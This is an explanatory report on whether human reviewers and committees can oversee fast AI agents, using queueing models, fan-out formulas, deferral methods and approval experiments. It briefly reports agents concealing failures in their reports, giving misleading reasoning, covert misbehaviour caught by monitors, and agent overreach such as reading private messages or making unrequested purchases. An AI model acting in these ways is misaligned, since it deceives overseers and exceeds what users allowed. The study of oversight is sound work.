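# Can human committees keep pace with fast-acting AI agents?

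## What deliberative oversight of AI agents is, and why speed matters

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. It acts on the world through tools such as a web browser, a payment system or a program that runs commands on a computer. In deliberative oversight, people weigh the reasons in a case, usually as a group, before they decide what an agent may do. Speed matters because an agent takes its next step within seconds, while a group of people may need days or months to decide a hard case.

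Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. The model receives a task and a description of the tools it can use, then produces a next step. Other software carries out that step and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the task is done. Nobody writes out the steps in advance, which makes agents useful but also hard to test. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on human oversight, points out that developers cannot list every sequence of actions an agent might take, so somebody has to judge its actions while it runs. The harms it considers include deleted files, unauthorized payments and the release of private data.

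### How a case reaches a person

Escalation means handing a decision from the agent to a human reviewer or committee. It starts with a trigger, such as a fixed rule (every payment above a certain sum), a signal from the agent, or an alarm from a separate monitoring program. The software then suspends the action, or the agent takes a holding action, a safe and reversible step that gives the reviewer time to decide. The reviewer reads a description of the case and makes a decision, which the agent then follows. The escalation rate is the share of an agent's actions that go through this process.

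This can go wrong before a human makes any judgement. The trigger may miss the case, or the description may mislead, since the agent often writes it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasoning that did not reflect what drove their actions, or filed reports that concealed failures.

The simplest form of escalation is the permission prompt, a request that one person approve or refuse a single agent action. Nearly all the direct evidence on human review of agents concerns permission prompts, but committees have a different job.

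Suppose a hospital group uses an agent to buy and ship medicines. At 3 a.m. the group's warehouse holds the last twenty doses of a scarce drug, and a contract requires the group to send them to a clinic on the 4 a.m. van. The clinic has planned treatments around the delivery. A message then arrives from another hospital that has run out and has patients who need the drug. Both the clinic and the hospital have a real claim to the doses, and the agent can either honour the contract or divert them.

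The software might present this to the night pharmacist as a yes-or-no permission prompt to cancel the delivery. A careful pharmacist would check that the order number is right, that the agent has the authority to cancel and that the message from the other hospital is genuine. Even if all of this is in order, the pharmacist must still decide whether a promise the clinic relied on should give way to a more urgent need elsewhere. A conflict like this between values or duties is a novel dilemma if no existing rule or past decision settles it. Two competent reviewers should usually agree on whether a command is dangerous, because that is mostly a question of fact, but well-informed people can agree on every fact of a novel dilemma and still disagree about what to do.

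Findings about permission prompts carry over to committees only in part. A study of tired programmers approving commands is informative about attention, but much less so about whether five people weighing a case will decide well. The two are directly linked in one way, though, because a dilemma may arrive among the routine prompts and look just like them. Mitchell and colleagues draw on dual-process theory from psychology, which separates fast, habitual judgement from slow, effortful reasoning. They argue that fast judgement dominates when decisions are routine, and that people do not easily switch to slow reasoning in the middle of a task. A pharmacist who has approved sixty cancellations that night may well approve the sixty-first without noticing that it raises a different kind of question.

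### What a committee adds

One person can deliberate, but a committee can bring more knowledge and more viewpoints to a decision. In the hospital example, a pharmacist may know of a substitute drug, a physician can judge how long the patients can wait, a lawyer can estimate what a breach of contract would cost, and a patient advocate may object to how the others have framed the choice. Members also have to persuade one another, so they state their reasons, which, if written down, can guide the next case better than a click on "approve".

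Legitimacy is another reason to have a committee decide. The clinic that loses its doses is more likely to accept a ruling from a body with a mandate to make it than the choice of whoever happened to be on shift. The law can require something similar. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, a review of how people supervise automated systems, Manheim and Homewood (2025) note that oversight for legal purposes sometimes requires human accountability for the result as well as human participation.

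These are advantages in principle, but a group can defer to its most confident member or to the agent's own recommendation. Manheim and Homewood also cite a study of company boards, which are committees with formal power over an organization. The study concluded that boards cannot manage control, monitoring and oversight at once.

### Oversight and control

A committee's usefulness depends heavily on the difference between oversight and control, which people often treat as synonyms. For Manheim and Homewood, control acts before or during operation and aims to prevent failures, as a spending limit built into the purchasing agent does. Oversight works at the level of policy and governance, or after the event, and often aims to detect failures, repair them or create incentives against the next one. A monthly audit of the deliveries the agent cancelled is an example of oversight.

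They add that oversight can prevent harm only if it comes with some form of control. If the ethics committee rules at 9 a.m. on a van that left at 4 a.m., it can order compensation and write a rule for next time, but the doses are gone. A holding action stops the van so that the committee can still decide where the drug goes. But a pause can also do harm, and one that is safe for twenty minutes may not be safe for six hours. If patients at the second hospital need the drug before dawn, keeping it in the warehouse until the committee meets harms them as much as a refusal would.

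Live human oversight, in their account, works only when the supervisor understands the system and can step in before the damage occurs. They give fuel injection in a car engine as an example of a process too fast for this, which engineers control with fixed limits instead. Watching a language model change complex software also achieves little, because even the software's developers often do not understand what a change will do. Fixed limits would not help in the hospital case, because nobody has yet set a limit for a novel dilemma.

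Manheim and Homewood also warn about designs that include a human only "to check a box". The result is usually called rubber-stamping, where reviewers approve cases without examining them and the review no longer changes outcomes. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, cites classic flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots failed to act on problems that the automated system had missed, or followed its faulty prompts without cross-checking them. Error rates were around 55% in scenarios where the pilots had the information to catch the error. Another cause is approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. A lighter workload would not remove automation bias, because it can affect even a reviewer's first case of the day.

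### Three speeds

An agent's step takes seconds. A single approver needs seconds to minutes if they are awake and at the screen. A committee needs days to months because its members have to receive the papers, find a time to meet, debate and write down a decision, though emergency panels can be faster. In the hospital example, the agent could cancel the delivery before anyone had read the message, the night pharmacist could answer in five minutes, and the ethics committee might not meet until next Thursday.

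In September 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post partly about how well it oversees its own agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitor screens every action before it is carried out, usually within seconds. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report on the same post, adds that the company counted more than a billion agent decisions that month and that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000.

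A billion decisions in a month is over 370 a second. If they all came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made one roughly every 80 seconds. At that rate, an agent would make about 15,000 decisions while a committee spent two weeks on one case.

The blocked actions alone come to nearly 700 a day. Reviewing each for five minutes would fill the working day of about seven people, with no breaks. If each went to a committee for an hour, the company would need around 85 committees sitting eight hours a day. Nobody would propose this, since most blocked actions presumably raise an ordinary security question rather than a dilemma. But a committee could review only a small share of the actions, so much depends on how those are selected.

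Anthropic already sends only a very small share of agent activity to human reviewers. Mint describes a second system, which examines agents' actions after the fact. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach humans, or one flagged transcript in 2,000. Manheim and Homewood would call the monitor that blocks actions control and the review of transcripts oversight. Neither system involves a committee ruling on a dilemma while an agent waits. All of these figures come from Anthropic itself.

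Slow human answers already hold agents up in ordinary work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of the company's own workforce, call human attention the bottleneck for agent output. They estimate that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports from the same study that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains that this figure covers interactive sessions, in which the agents were waiting for new instructions. Much of the delay may therefore come from employees who have not yet thought of the next task or are on a break. The study concerns individuals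 directing routine work, and if they keep agents waiting most of the time, a committee is unlikely to be quicker.

### What European law asks of overseers

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, makes human oversight a legal duty for the systems it classes as high-risk. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

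- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article names
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The safe halt is close to a holding action. The article comes closest to requiring a group decision in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum uses. These checks guard against error, but the people making them need not discuss anything. The article doesn't limit how long a human decision may take or how many cases each overseer may handle.

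Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize governance frameworks for listing what overseers must be able to do while barely addressing whether they realistically can at each decision point. The AI Act's clause on automation bias requires awareness of the bias, but awareness doesn't give a reviewer with forty requests in the queue more time to examine each one. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that the Act also divides responsibility for the problem unevenly between the companies that provide a system and those that deploy it. European data protection law is stricter on one point. According to the World Economic Forum article, where that law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, regulators do not accept a token human review, and the reviewer needs the authority to overrule the machine and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data.

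Article 14 does not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending law, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online edition of the Act, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes biometric identification. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk under Annex I, which covers products already regulated by EU safety law. A hospital's purchasing agent does not obviously fit either annex, so the article might not cover the 3 a.m. case at all.

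### The question in testable form

Whether committees can keep pace with agents depends on quantities that researchers can measure. One is the share of cases that an organization can escalate. Capacity, the number of cases a reviewer or committee can decide carefully in a given time, limits that share. A committee that decides twenty cases a month could decide one in 50 million of the decisions that Anthropic counted in August. Whether that is enough depends on how many of those decisions pose a novel dilemma, and that number is unknown.

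Another is the wait between the escalation and the agent receiving an answer. Whether that wait is too long depends on how long the holding action stays safe. In the hospital example, the holding action is safe for at most an hour if the van cannot be held, and perhaps longer if it can.

Whether review still changes outcomes is harder to measure than the share of cases reviewed or how long they wait. A high approval rate does not prove rubber-stamping, because a good agent will mostly propose the right thing. A better test is to plant proposals known to be wrong and count how many the reviewers stop. For novel dilemmas there may be no agreed wrong answer to plant, so a researcher would have to compare the rushed decision and its reasons with those of a similar panel that had ample time. If a committee's capacity is fixed, escalating more cases eventually makes each one wait longer or get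 less thought. A claim that the committee keeps pace therefore needs all three measurements from the same stream of cases.

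## Mathematical models of how much a human reviewer or committee can handle

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a first estimate of how long a committee keeps an agent waiting. If a committee can decide an average of *m* cases a week, and cases arrive at random at a lower average rate of *a* a week, the average time from escalation to decision is 1/(*m* − *a*) weeks. A committee that can decide ten cases a week therefore takes an average of half a week per case when eight arrive each week, and two weeks when 9.5 arrive. At ten arrivals a week, the average wait has no limit, even though the committee seems just able to keep up.

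This result, like most of those that follow, comes from arithmetic or simulation and shows what would happen under certain assumptions. None of these models uses data from committees that rule on agents' dilemmas.

### Why waits grow before capacity runs out

The formula comes from counting pending cases. Over a long period, the backlog grows from three cases to four as often as it shrinks from four to three. Cases arrive at rate a, and the committee decides them at rate m when it has any pending, so it spends a/m times as long with four cases pending as with three. The same ratio holds between any other backlog and the one a case smaller. With a = 8 and m = 10, no cases are pending 20% of the time, one is pending 16% of the time, and so on, so the average backlog is four cases. Since eight cases arrive each week, each must stay half a week on average to keep four pending. Cases wait even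 though the committee is idle a fifth of the time, because it cannot use idle hours to decide cases that have not yet arrived.

Some cases wait much longer than the average. One in twenty takes more than a week and a half when eight cases arrive, and more than six weeks when 9.5 do.

The formula holds only if cases arrive independently, the committee takes them in order, and the time they need varies widely, with many quick cases and a few very long ones. If every case took the same time, the two averages would fall to 0.3 weeks and just over one week. Other departures from the assumptions make the wait longer. For example, fifty agents that run on the same model may all meet the same problem on the same morning. Meeting only on Thursdays also adds about half a week to the average wait for cases that arrive at random times, even with no backlog.

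Fifty agents that each carry out 200 consequential actions on each of five working days produce 50,000 actions a week. To send the committee eight cases a week, they can escalate one action in 6,250. If they escalate one in 5,000, they send ten, and the backlog never clears. Adding thirteen agents at the one-in-6,250 rate would have the same effect. The escalation rate therefore has to be set very precisely, without knowing how many dilemmas the agents will meet. Tolerating longer waits doesn't help much, since going from eight cases a week to 9.5 quadruples the wait for 19% more decisions.

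Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, use the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster and at greater scale than their human overseers can keep up with. They warn that it can begin long before any visible failure. They propose a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When the load exceeds that limit, the system must slow its agents or pause the low-priority ones, which lowers a, or add reviewers, which raises m. Reid and colleagues mostly have in mind people who approve a stream of actions, but a committee has the same options.

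*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal limits on what agents may do, fixes the escalation rate in advance as part of an agent's mandate. A surge in escalations then narrows the agent's scope or triggers a requirement for a second approver. Narrowing the scope should shorten the queue, but requiring a second approver could lengthen it, because the same staff could then decide only half as many cases.

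A committee can also keep its queue short by rushing. To hold the wait at half a week with 20 cases arriving each week, it would have to decide 22 cases a week, which leaves less than half the original time for each. This would not show up as a problem in the queueing formula, which treats a rubber-stamped decision the same as a careful one.

### The limit on a single project

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, describes how much a whole process speeds up when one part of it gets faster. If human deliberation takes up a share f of a project's original duration, and agents do the rest s times as fast, the whole project runs 1/(f + (1 − f)/s) times as fast. As s grows, (1 − f)/s shrinks towards zero, so the overall speedup cannot exceed 1/f, however fast the agents are.

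If a ten-week project includes one week of deliberation, agents that work ten times faster finish the other nine weeks of work in 0.9 weeks. The project then takes 1.9 weeks, which is 5.3 times faster. Agents that work a hundred times faster shorten it to 1.09 weeks, which is 9.2 times faster. Even with instantaneous agents, the week of deliberation remains, so the project can be at most ten times faster.

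The most that faster agents can speed up work may be very little. Waiting made up 80% of the elapsed time in Anthropic's interactive sessions. If all of it counted as deliberation, infinitely fast agents would make those sessions only 1.25 times faster.

Amdahl's law treats the deliberation time as fixed, so it may overstate the speedup, because faster agents may also lengthen the queue. Suppose the week of deliberation consists of two escalations of half a week each, the average wait when eight cases arrive each week. Faster projects make room for new ones, which also send cases. If arrivals rise to 9.5 a week, the two escalations take four weeks in total. With agents that are ten times faster, the project then takes 4.9 weeks, which is about twice as fast as the original rather than 5.3 times as fast.

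An agent can do other work while it waits for a decision. The law applies to the duration of one project, and an organization may run many at once. But the committee's capacity also limits how many projects the organization can complete. If each project requires two escalations and the committee can decide ten a week, the organization can complete at most five projects a week.

### How many agents one person can supervise

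Researchers on human-robot interaction studied a related problem in the early 2000s, when they wanted to know how many robots one person could operate at once. They call this number the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give the formula

FO = (IE + NT) / IE

NT is the neglect time, how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. IE is the interaction effort, roughly the time a person spends on the robot each time it needs attention. If an agent works alone for 19 minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can supervise twenty agents. If each interaction takes four minutes, one person can supervise just under six.

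The formula also works for a committee if the committee counts as one supervisor. In the queueing example, fifty agents send eight cases a week, so each agent sends one about every 250 working hours. A committee that decides ten cases in a forty-hour week spends four hours on each. Its fan-out is about 63, almost exactly the number of agents at which the backlog stops clearing. Fan-out is therefore an upper limit, and a committee has to supervise fewer agents if it wants to answer quickly.

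The real number is lower still, because interaction effort rises with the number of machines. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood split the time a person spends on a robot into four parts: checking which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. Checking takes longer when there are more robots, and recalling takes longer when their situations vary more. A committee member would likewise have to relearn a project they last read about six weeks ago.

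Olsen and Wood also replace neglect time with activity time, which is how long a robot makes progress after a command, and divide it by the interaction time. This ratio covers machines that keep moving while a person attends to them. A car moves while its driver steers but can hardly be left alone, so nobody can drive two at once. A factory robot may run for months after a day of setup. Olsen and Wood made the change because their first method, timing how long a robot could keep working by itself, gave figures that were too high. Users often stepped in early because they saw a robot heading for a dead end or didn't trust it.

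More autonomy does not always raise fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that can work alone for a long time but needs its instructions in formal logic. Writing those instructions takes so long that the person has less free time than before. Something similar could happen with agents that settle every easy case themselves. The committee would receive fewer cases, but each would be harder and take longer.

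None of this includes the time that machines spend waiting for a busy operator. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) included this waiting time in a simulation of one person supervising several drones. The predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67%, mostly because of delays while operators lost track of the situation. Even with highly automated drones that needed the operator only for exceptions, it fell by 36%. A 36% reduction would bring the 63 agents down to about 40, though nobody knows whether the figure applies to committees. A committee facing a dilemma has to decide which of two goals should take priority, whereas a drone operator usually knows what the mission is for.

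### Five people together or five people apart

A committee of five spends five people's time on each case. Suppose each member votes independently and is right 70% of the time. The majority is right when at least three members are. Exactly three are right in 31% of cases, four in 36% and all five in 17%, so the majority is right 84% of the time.

Five people can decide five times as many cases working alone as they can on a committee where everyone reads every case. If each case takes a reader one hour and each person has ten hours a week, the committee decides ten cases a week and gets 8.4 right on average. Working alone, the five people decide fifty cases a week and get an average of 35 right and 15 wrong.

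Whether that is better depends on the forty cases the committee never reaches. If the agent acts on its own choice in those, the committee and the agent together make more right decisions than the five individuals would only if the agent is right more than about two thirds of the time. This comparison treats every mistake as equally serious. When a few cases matter far more than the rest, it makes sense to send those to the committee and the others to individuals, provided someone can tell them apart in advance.

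If the committee polled its members one at a time and stopped as soon as three agreed, it would reach the same decisions with an average of 3.9 votes per case instead of five.

The figure of 84% assumes that members make mistakes independently. Suppose the agent's description omits a decisive fact in a fifth of cases, and every member gets those cases wrong. A member who is right 70% of the time overall must then be right in 87.5% of the other cases. The majority is right 79% of the time, and no committee of any size can exceed 80%. Giving the members a second source of information about each case would help more than adding a sixth member.

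Voting can also make a committee less accurate than a single member. When each member has only a 40% chance of being right about a case, the majority is right 32% of the time. A novel dilemma could be such a case if it resembles familiar ones closely enough to mislead people who rely on experience.

The calculations so far assume that members vote without discussion. If they also discuss each case for an hour, the committee's capacity drops from ten cases a week to five. Eight cases arrive each week, so the backlog would keep growing. Even if discussion made every decision right, the committee would make five right decisions a week instead of 8.4. Discussing only the cases on which the first votes split would save little time, because independent members who are each right 70% of the time are unanimous in only 17% of cases.

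Discussion might still be worth the time, because it can reveal a fact missing from the agent's description. The voting model also does not measure the value of a committee's written reasons or its legitimacy, and it assumes every case has a right answer, which a novel dilemma may not have.

### When more escalation makes review worse

In all these calculations, reviewers stay equally accurate however many cases they see. Turan (2026) drops that assumption in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, which simulates one person, rather than a committee, approving a coding agent's actions through permission prompts.

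Turan, an independent researcher, labelled 125 agent actions by hand: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The set leans towards hard cases, and 54 of the actions, such as installing a software package, are ambiguous. Software called a guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for the clear cases and a language model for the rest. The guard escalates actions that score at or above a threshold to the reviewer, and the agent carries out the others without review.

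The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, follows the function

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to review number C. Each review after that lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, until the chance levels off at 20% after forty more reviews. With a capacity of 25, the chance starts to fall at the 26th review and reaches 20% at the 65th.

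A dangerous action can get through because the guard never escalates it or because a tired reviewer approves it. Escalating more actions reduces the guard's misses but increases the reviewer's. Turan varied the escalation threshold and recorded the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through, counting both those that needed approval and those that should have been blocked.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
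|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25 reviews, escalating everything lets about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions through, compared with 35 at the best escalation rate. That rate is 64% of the 125 actions, or 80 reviews, which is still far above the reviewer's capacity. The guard judges these hard cases so poorly that it can avoid all misses only by escalating practically every safe action too, and a tired reviewer who catches one dangerous action in five is better than no reviewer.

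Escalating everything does worse because the reviewer takes the actions in the order they arrive, so an early false alarm uses up attention the reviewer needs for a later dangerous action. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the sequence, the reliability function implies that the reviewer would let about 52% of them through under full escalation, so the 57% that Turan reports probably reflects where they fall in the sequence.

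If the reviewer could instead start with the riskiest actions, the low-risk ones would come last and couldn't tire the reviewer before anything more important. Each dangerous action among them would still have at least a 20% chance of being caught, so escalating everything would never let more danger through than escalating only some actions. A programmer answering live prompts can't reorder them this way, but a committee with a list of pending cases can, as long as the agents can wait.

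Turan acknowledges that the pattern follows directly from the assumed decline in reliability and that the simulation did not measure fatigue in anyone. A real reviewer also makes mistakes when fresh, so the true share of dangerous actions that get through would be higher. The function also does not allow for recovery after a break.

The labels are a further weakness because they are one person's judgement. To see how far others might disagree, Turan had a language model label the same actions while playing three reviewers: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. This suggests that many of the labels are debatable, but AI personas are weak evidence of how much human reviewers would disagree.

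### Choosing which cases people see

Turan borrowed the ideas of limited capacity and fatigue from research on learning to defer, in which software learns which cases to decide itself and which to leave to a person. A simple version sends each case to whoever is most likely to get it right, so an expert who is better than everyone else at everything would receive every case.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, divide cases between software and human experts with a method called DeCCaF. One model estimates how likely the software is to be right about a case, and another estimates the same for each expert. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once to minimize the total expected cost of mistakes without exceeding anyone's workload limit. The batch size matters because daily limits are much stricter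 than the same total spread over a month. An organization can change the limits when staff are away without retraining the models.

They tested the method on synthetic applications for bank accounts, some of them fraudulent, with nine simulated fraud analysts. It lowered the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average. It also did significantly better than a rival method for assigning cases in five of six scenarios, and the result in the sixth was inconclusive. They warn that the best analysts could get the hardest cases, which would make their performance look worse.

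In DeCCaF, an analyst is as accurate on the last case of the day as on the first. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) adds fatigue in a method called FALCON. Its simulated expert improves during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve. At each step, the software decides whether to defer to the expert based on the case and how many cases the expert has already handled. Training rewards correct answers and penalizes using the expert more or less than a set budget allows.

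Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on tasks in which software and a simulated expert sorted images, such as tissue slides, into categories. FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods at every division of labour between the two, and its lead grew with the expert's fatigue. On one standard image set, its average accuracy across different divisions of labour was 0.8 points higher than that of the best earlier method when the expert hardly tired, and 5 points higher when the expert tired quickly.

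Another test used a fatigue curve from real radiologists, who caught 78% of abnormalities at the start of a session and 66% after 100 readings. FALCON again performed best, though the expert was still simulated. Another limitation is that every case tires the expert equally. That would be a poor assumption for a committee, because one dilemma can tire its members more than a day of routine approvals.

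Some evidence suggests that selecting cases for human review also works for agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which people reviewed either everything or only the cases a monitor had selected. Reviewing only the selected cases raised the detection rate for covert misbehaviour by about 15%, at a setting where 1% of harmless cases caused a false alarm. This result comes from one comparison at one setting and might not hold at others.

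DeCCaF and FALCON learn from cases with known answers, such as whether an application was fraudulent or what a slide showed. A novel dilemma has no known answer, so the software has little basis for estimating who would judge it well, or even for recognizing it. These methods may help a committee mainly by keeping routine cases away from it. Past decisions could also keep recurring dilemmas away from the committee, but how much this helps depends on how many of them precedent can settle.

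### What the agent does while it waits

The harm from a slow answer depends on what the agent does in the meantime. It can stop, proceed on its own judgement or take a holding action. In the hospital example, it is 3 a.m., the van for the clinic leaves at 4 a.m., and another hospital has just asked for the same twenty doses.

If the agent stops, the outcome depends on the delivery system's default. If warehouse staff have already loaded the doses, the doses go to the clinic as planned. If the doses can't be loaded without the agent's release, the van leaves without them, and neither the clinic nor the hospital gets the drug. Stopping is not neutral, because in both cases somebody loses the doses without anyone having weighed the two claims.

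If the agent proceeds, it either honours the contract or diverts the doses, and reports to the committee afterwards. Because nobody has to wait, this is the best option when mistakes are easy to undo. Here the choice is reversible until patients receive the drug, because the van can turn back.

A holding action would keep both choices open. The agent could reserve the doses, ask the driver to wait, and ask both places for the latest hour at which the drug would still help, though this would delay everything else on the van. Sending ten doses to each place is not a holding action, because nobody can reverse it after treatment starts. Ten doses may also be too few for either group of patients.

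The hold is useful only if a decision comes before it expires. In the queueing model, the chance of a decision within time t is 1 − e^(−(m − a)t). The committee that decides ten cases a week and receives eight would have about a 1% chance of ruling on a case within an hour, even if it sat around the clock, and a 25% chance within a day.

The night pharmacist is a much better match for a one-hour hold. If the pharmacist can answer twelve prompts an hour and receives six, they will answer a given prompt within the hour more than 99% of the time. On a busy night with eleven prompts an hour, that falls to 63%. The pharmacist could also use the hour to extend the hold, for example by finding a later van, to give a committee time to meet.

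A longer hold is worthwhile only if the delay does less harm than the mistakes it prevents. Suppose the agent would choose rightly 70% of the time and the committee 84%. Waiting for the committee then prevents 14 wrong decisions in every 100 cases, so it is worthwhile if each delay does less than 14% of the harm of a wrong decision. Holding the van for half an hour might well meet that condition, but waiting until next Thursday almost certainly would not.

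Holding actions also accumulate. With eight cases a week, the committee has an average of four pending, and with 9.5 it has nineteen. If each one ties up a van or a batch of medicine, the holds start to interfere with each other, because a van waiting for one ruling may be needed for another case. Each hold therefore needs an expiry time and an instruction for what to do when it expires. For the twenty doses, somebody needs to decide in advance where the van goes at 4.30 a.m. if nobody has answered.

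## Experiments on people who approve agent actions

In Turan's simulation, a fresh reviewer catches all dangerous actions and an exhausted one catches 20%. Real people did much worse in a large experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% later. Each participant answered permission prompts alone, so the result is only indirect evidence about committees.

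### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about the company's programming agent, describes an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

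Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, a setting in which software approves or blocks each action in the user's place. The testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
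|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Chance is not a serious worry with a sample this large. The margin of error on the 13.6% is about two percentage points.

The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. They blocked only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so placing a tester behind the classifier would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

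In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) agrees that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it would still let 11% of the commands through. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice assumes that someone reviewing one important change is far more alert than the testers were, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

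The testers' block rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. Approval fatigue probably explains the drop, but not most of the misses, because testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If breaks had kept testers at their early block rate, the overall rate would have risen only from 13.6% to about 17%.

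### How far the design supports the result

The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own code, so a careless approval could not destroy weeks of their work, as it can on a real project. Some testers may have noticed the command and approved it because it could do no real damage, and those approvals would still count as misses.

Other research suggests that stakes matter. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid crowd workers with no stake in the tasks or knowledge of them. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks that matched their work. These thirteen studies are a small sample and differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that 13.6% is too low, by an unknown amount, for programmers protecting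 their own projects.

The effect of the testers knowing they were being evaluated is harder to judge. People tend to take more care when someone is watching, so unobserved programmers might do even worse. But testers who thought they were being evaluated on their code or speed may have hurried through the prompts to do better on those. The researchers could not easily have told them the real purpose, since people who expect a dangerous command will look for one.

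Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier, and it published the result in the post announcing that auto mode had become the default. The vendor's records guard against miscounting, but the choice of commands could still favour the classifier. Anthropic designed the classifier to stop destructive and irreversible actions, and an outsider might have picked more commands that it misses. This makes the 89% less certain than the 13.6%, although a low human score also helps the company's case.

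Anthropic also does not report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in this experiment. A reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The omission matters most for the 5% block rate after fifty prompts. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, they barely distinguished dangerous commands from routine ones late in the session.

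Fatigue may not explain the decline, because Anthropic does not say that it randomized session length or when the dangerous prompt appeared. Suppose 60% of testers are careful and consistently block 25% of dangerous commands, while the other 40% are hasty and consistently block 5%. Together they block 17%. If only the hasty testers get through fifty prompts before the dangerous one arrives, the late block rate is 5%, even though no one has become less attentive. Randomizing the prompt's position in sessions of equal length would rule out this explanation. The overall figure of 13.6% does not depend on whether fatigue caused the decline.

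Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the result could mean that about one tester in seven is reliably alert, or that every tester is alert about one time in seven. Choosing better reviewers would help only in the first case.

### Actions that go beyond the request

People did much better at a different approval task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) analysed data from 113 US residents from outside the software industry, who supervised a scripted agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond what the user had asked for, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

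One group approved or denied every action. A second group reviewed only the ten actions that a language model had already selected, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model screens actions | Own standing rules |
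|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

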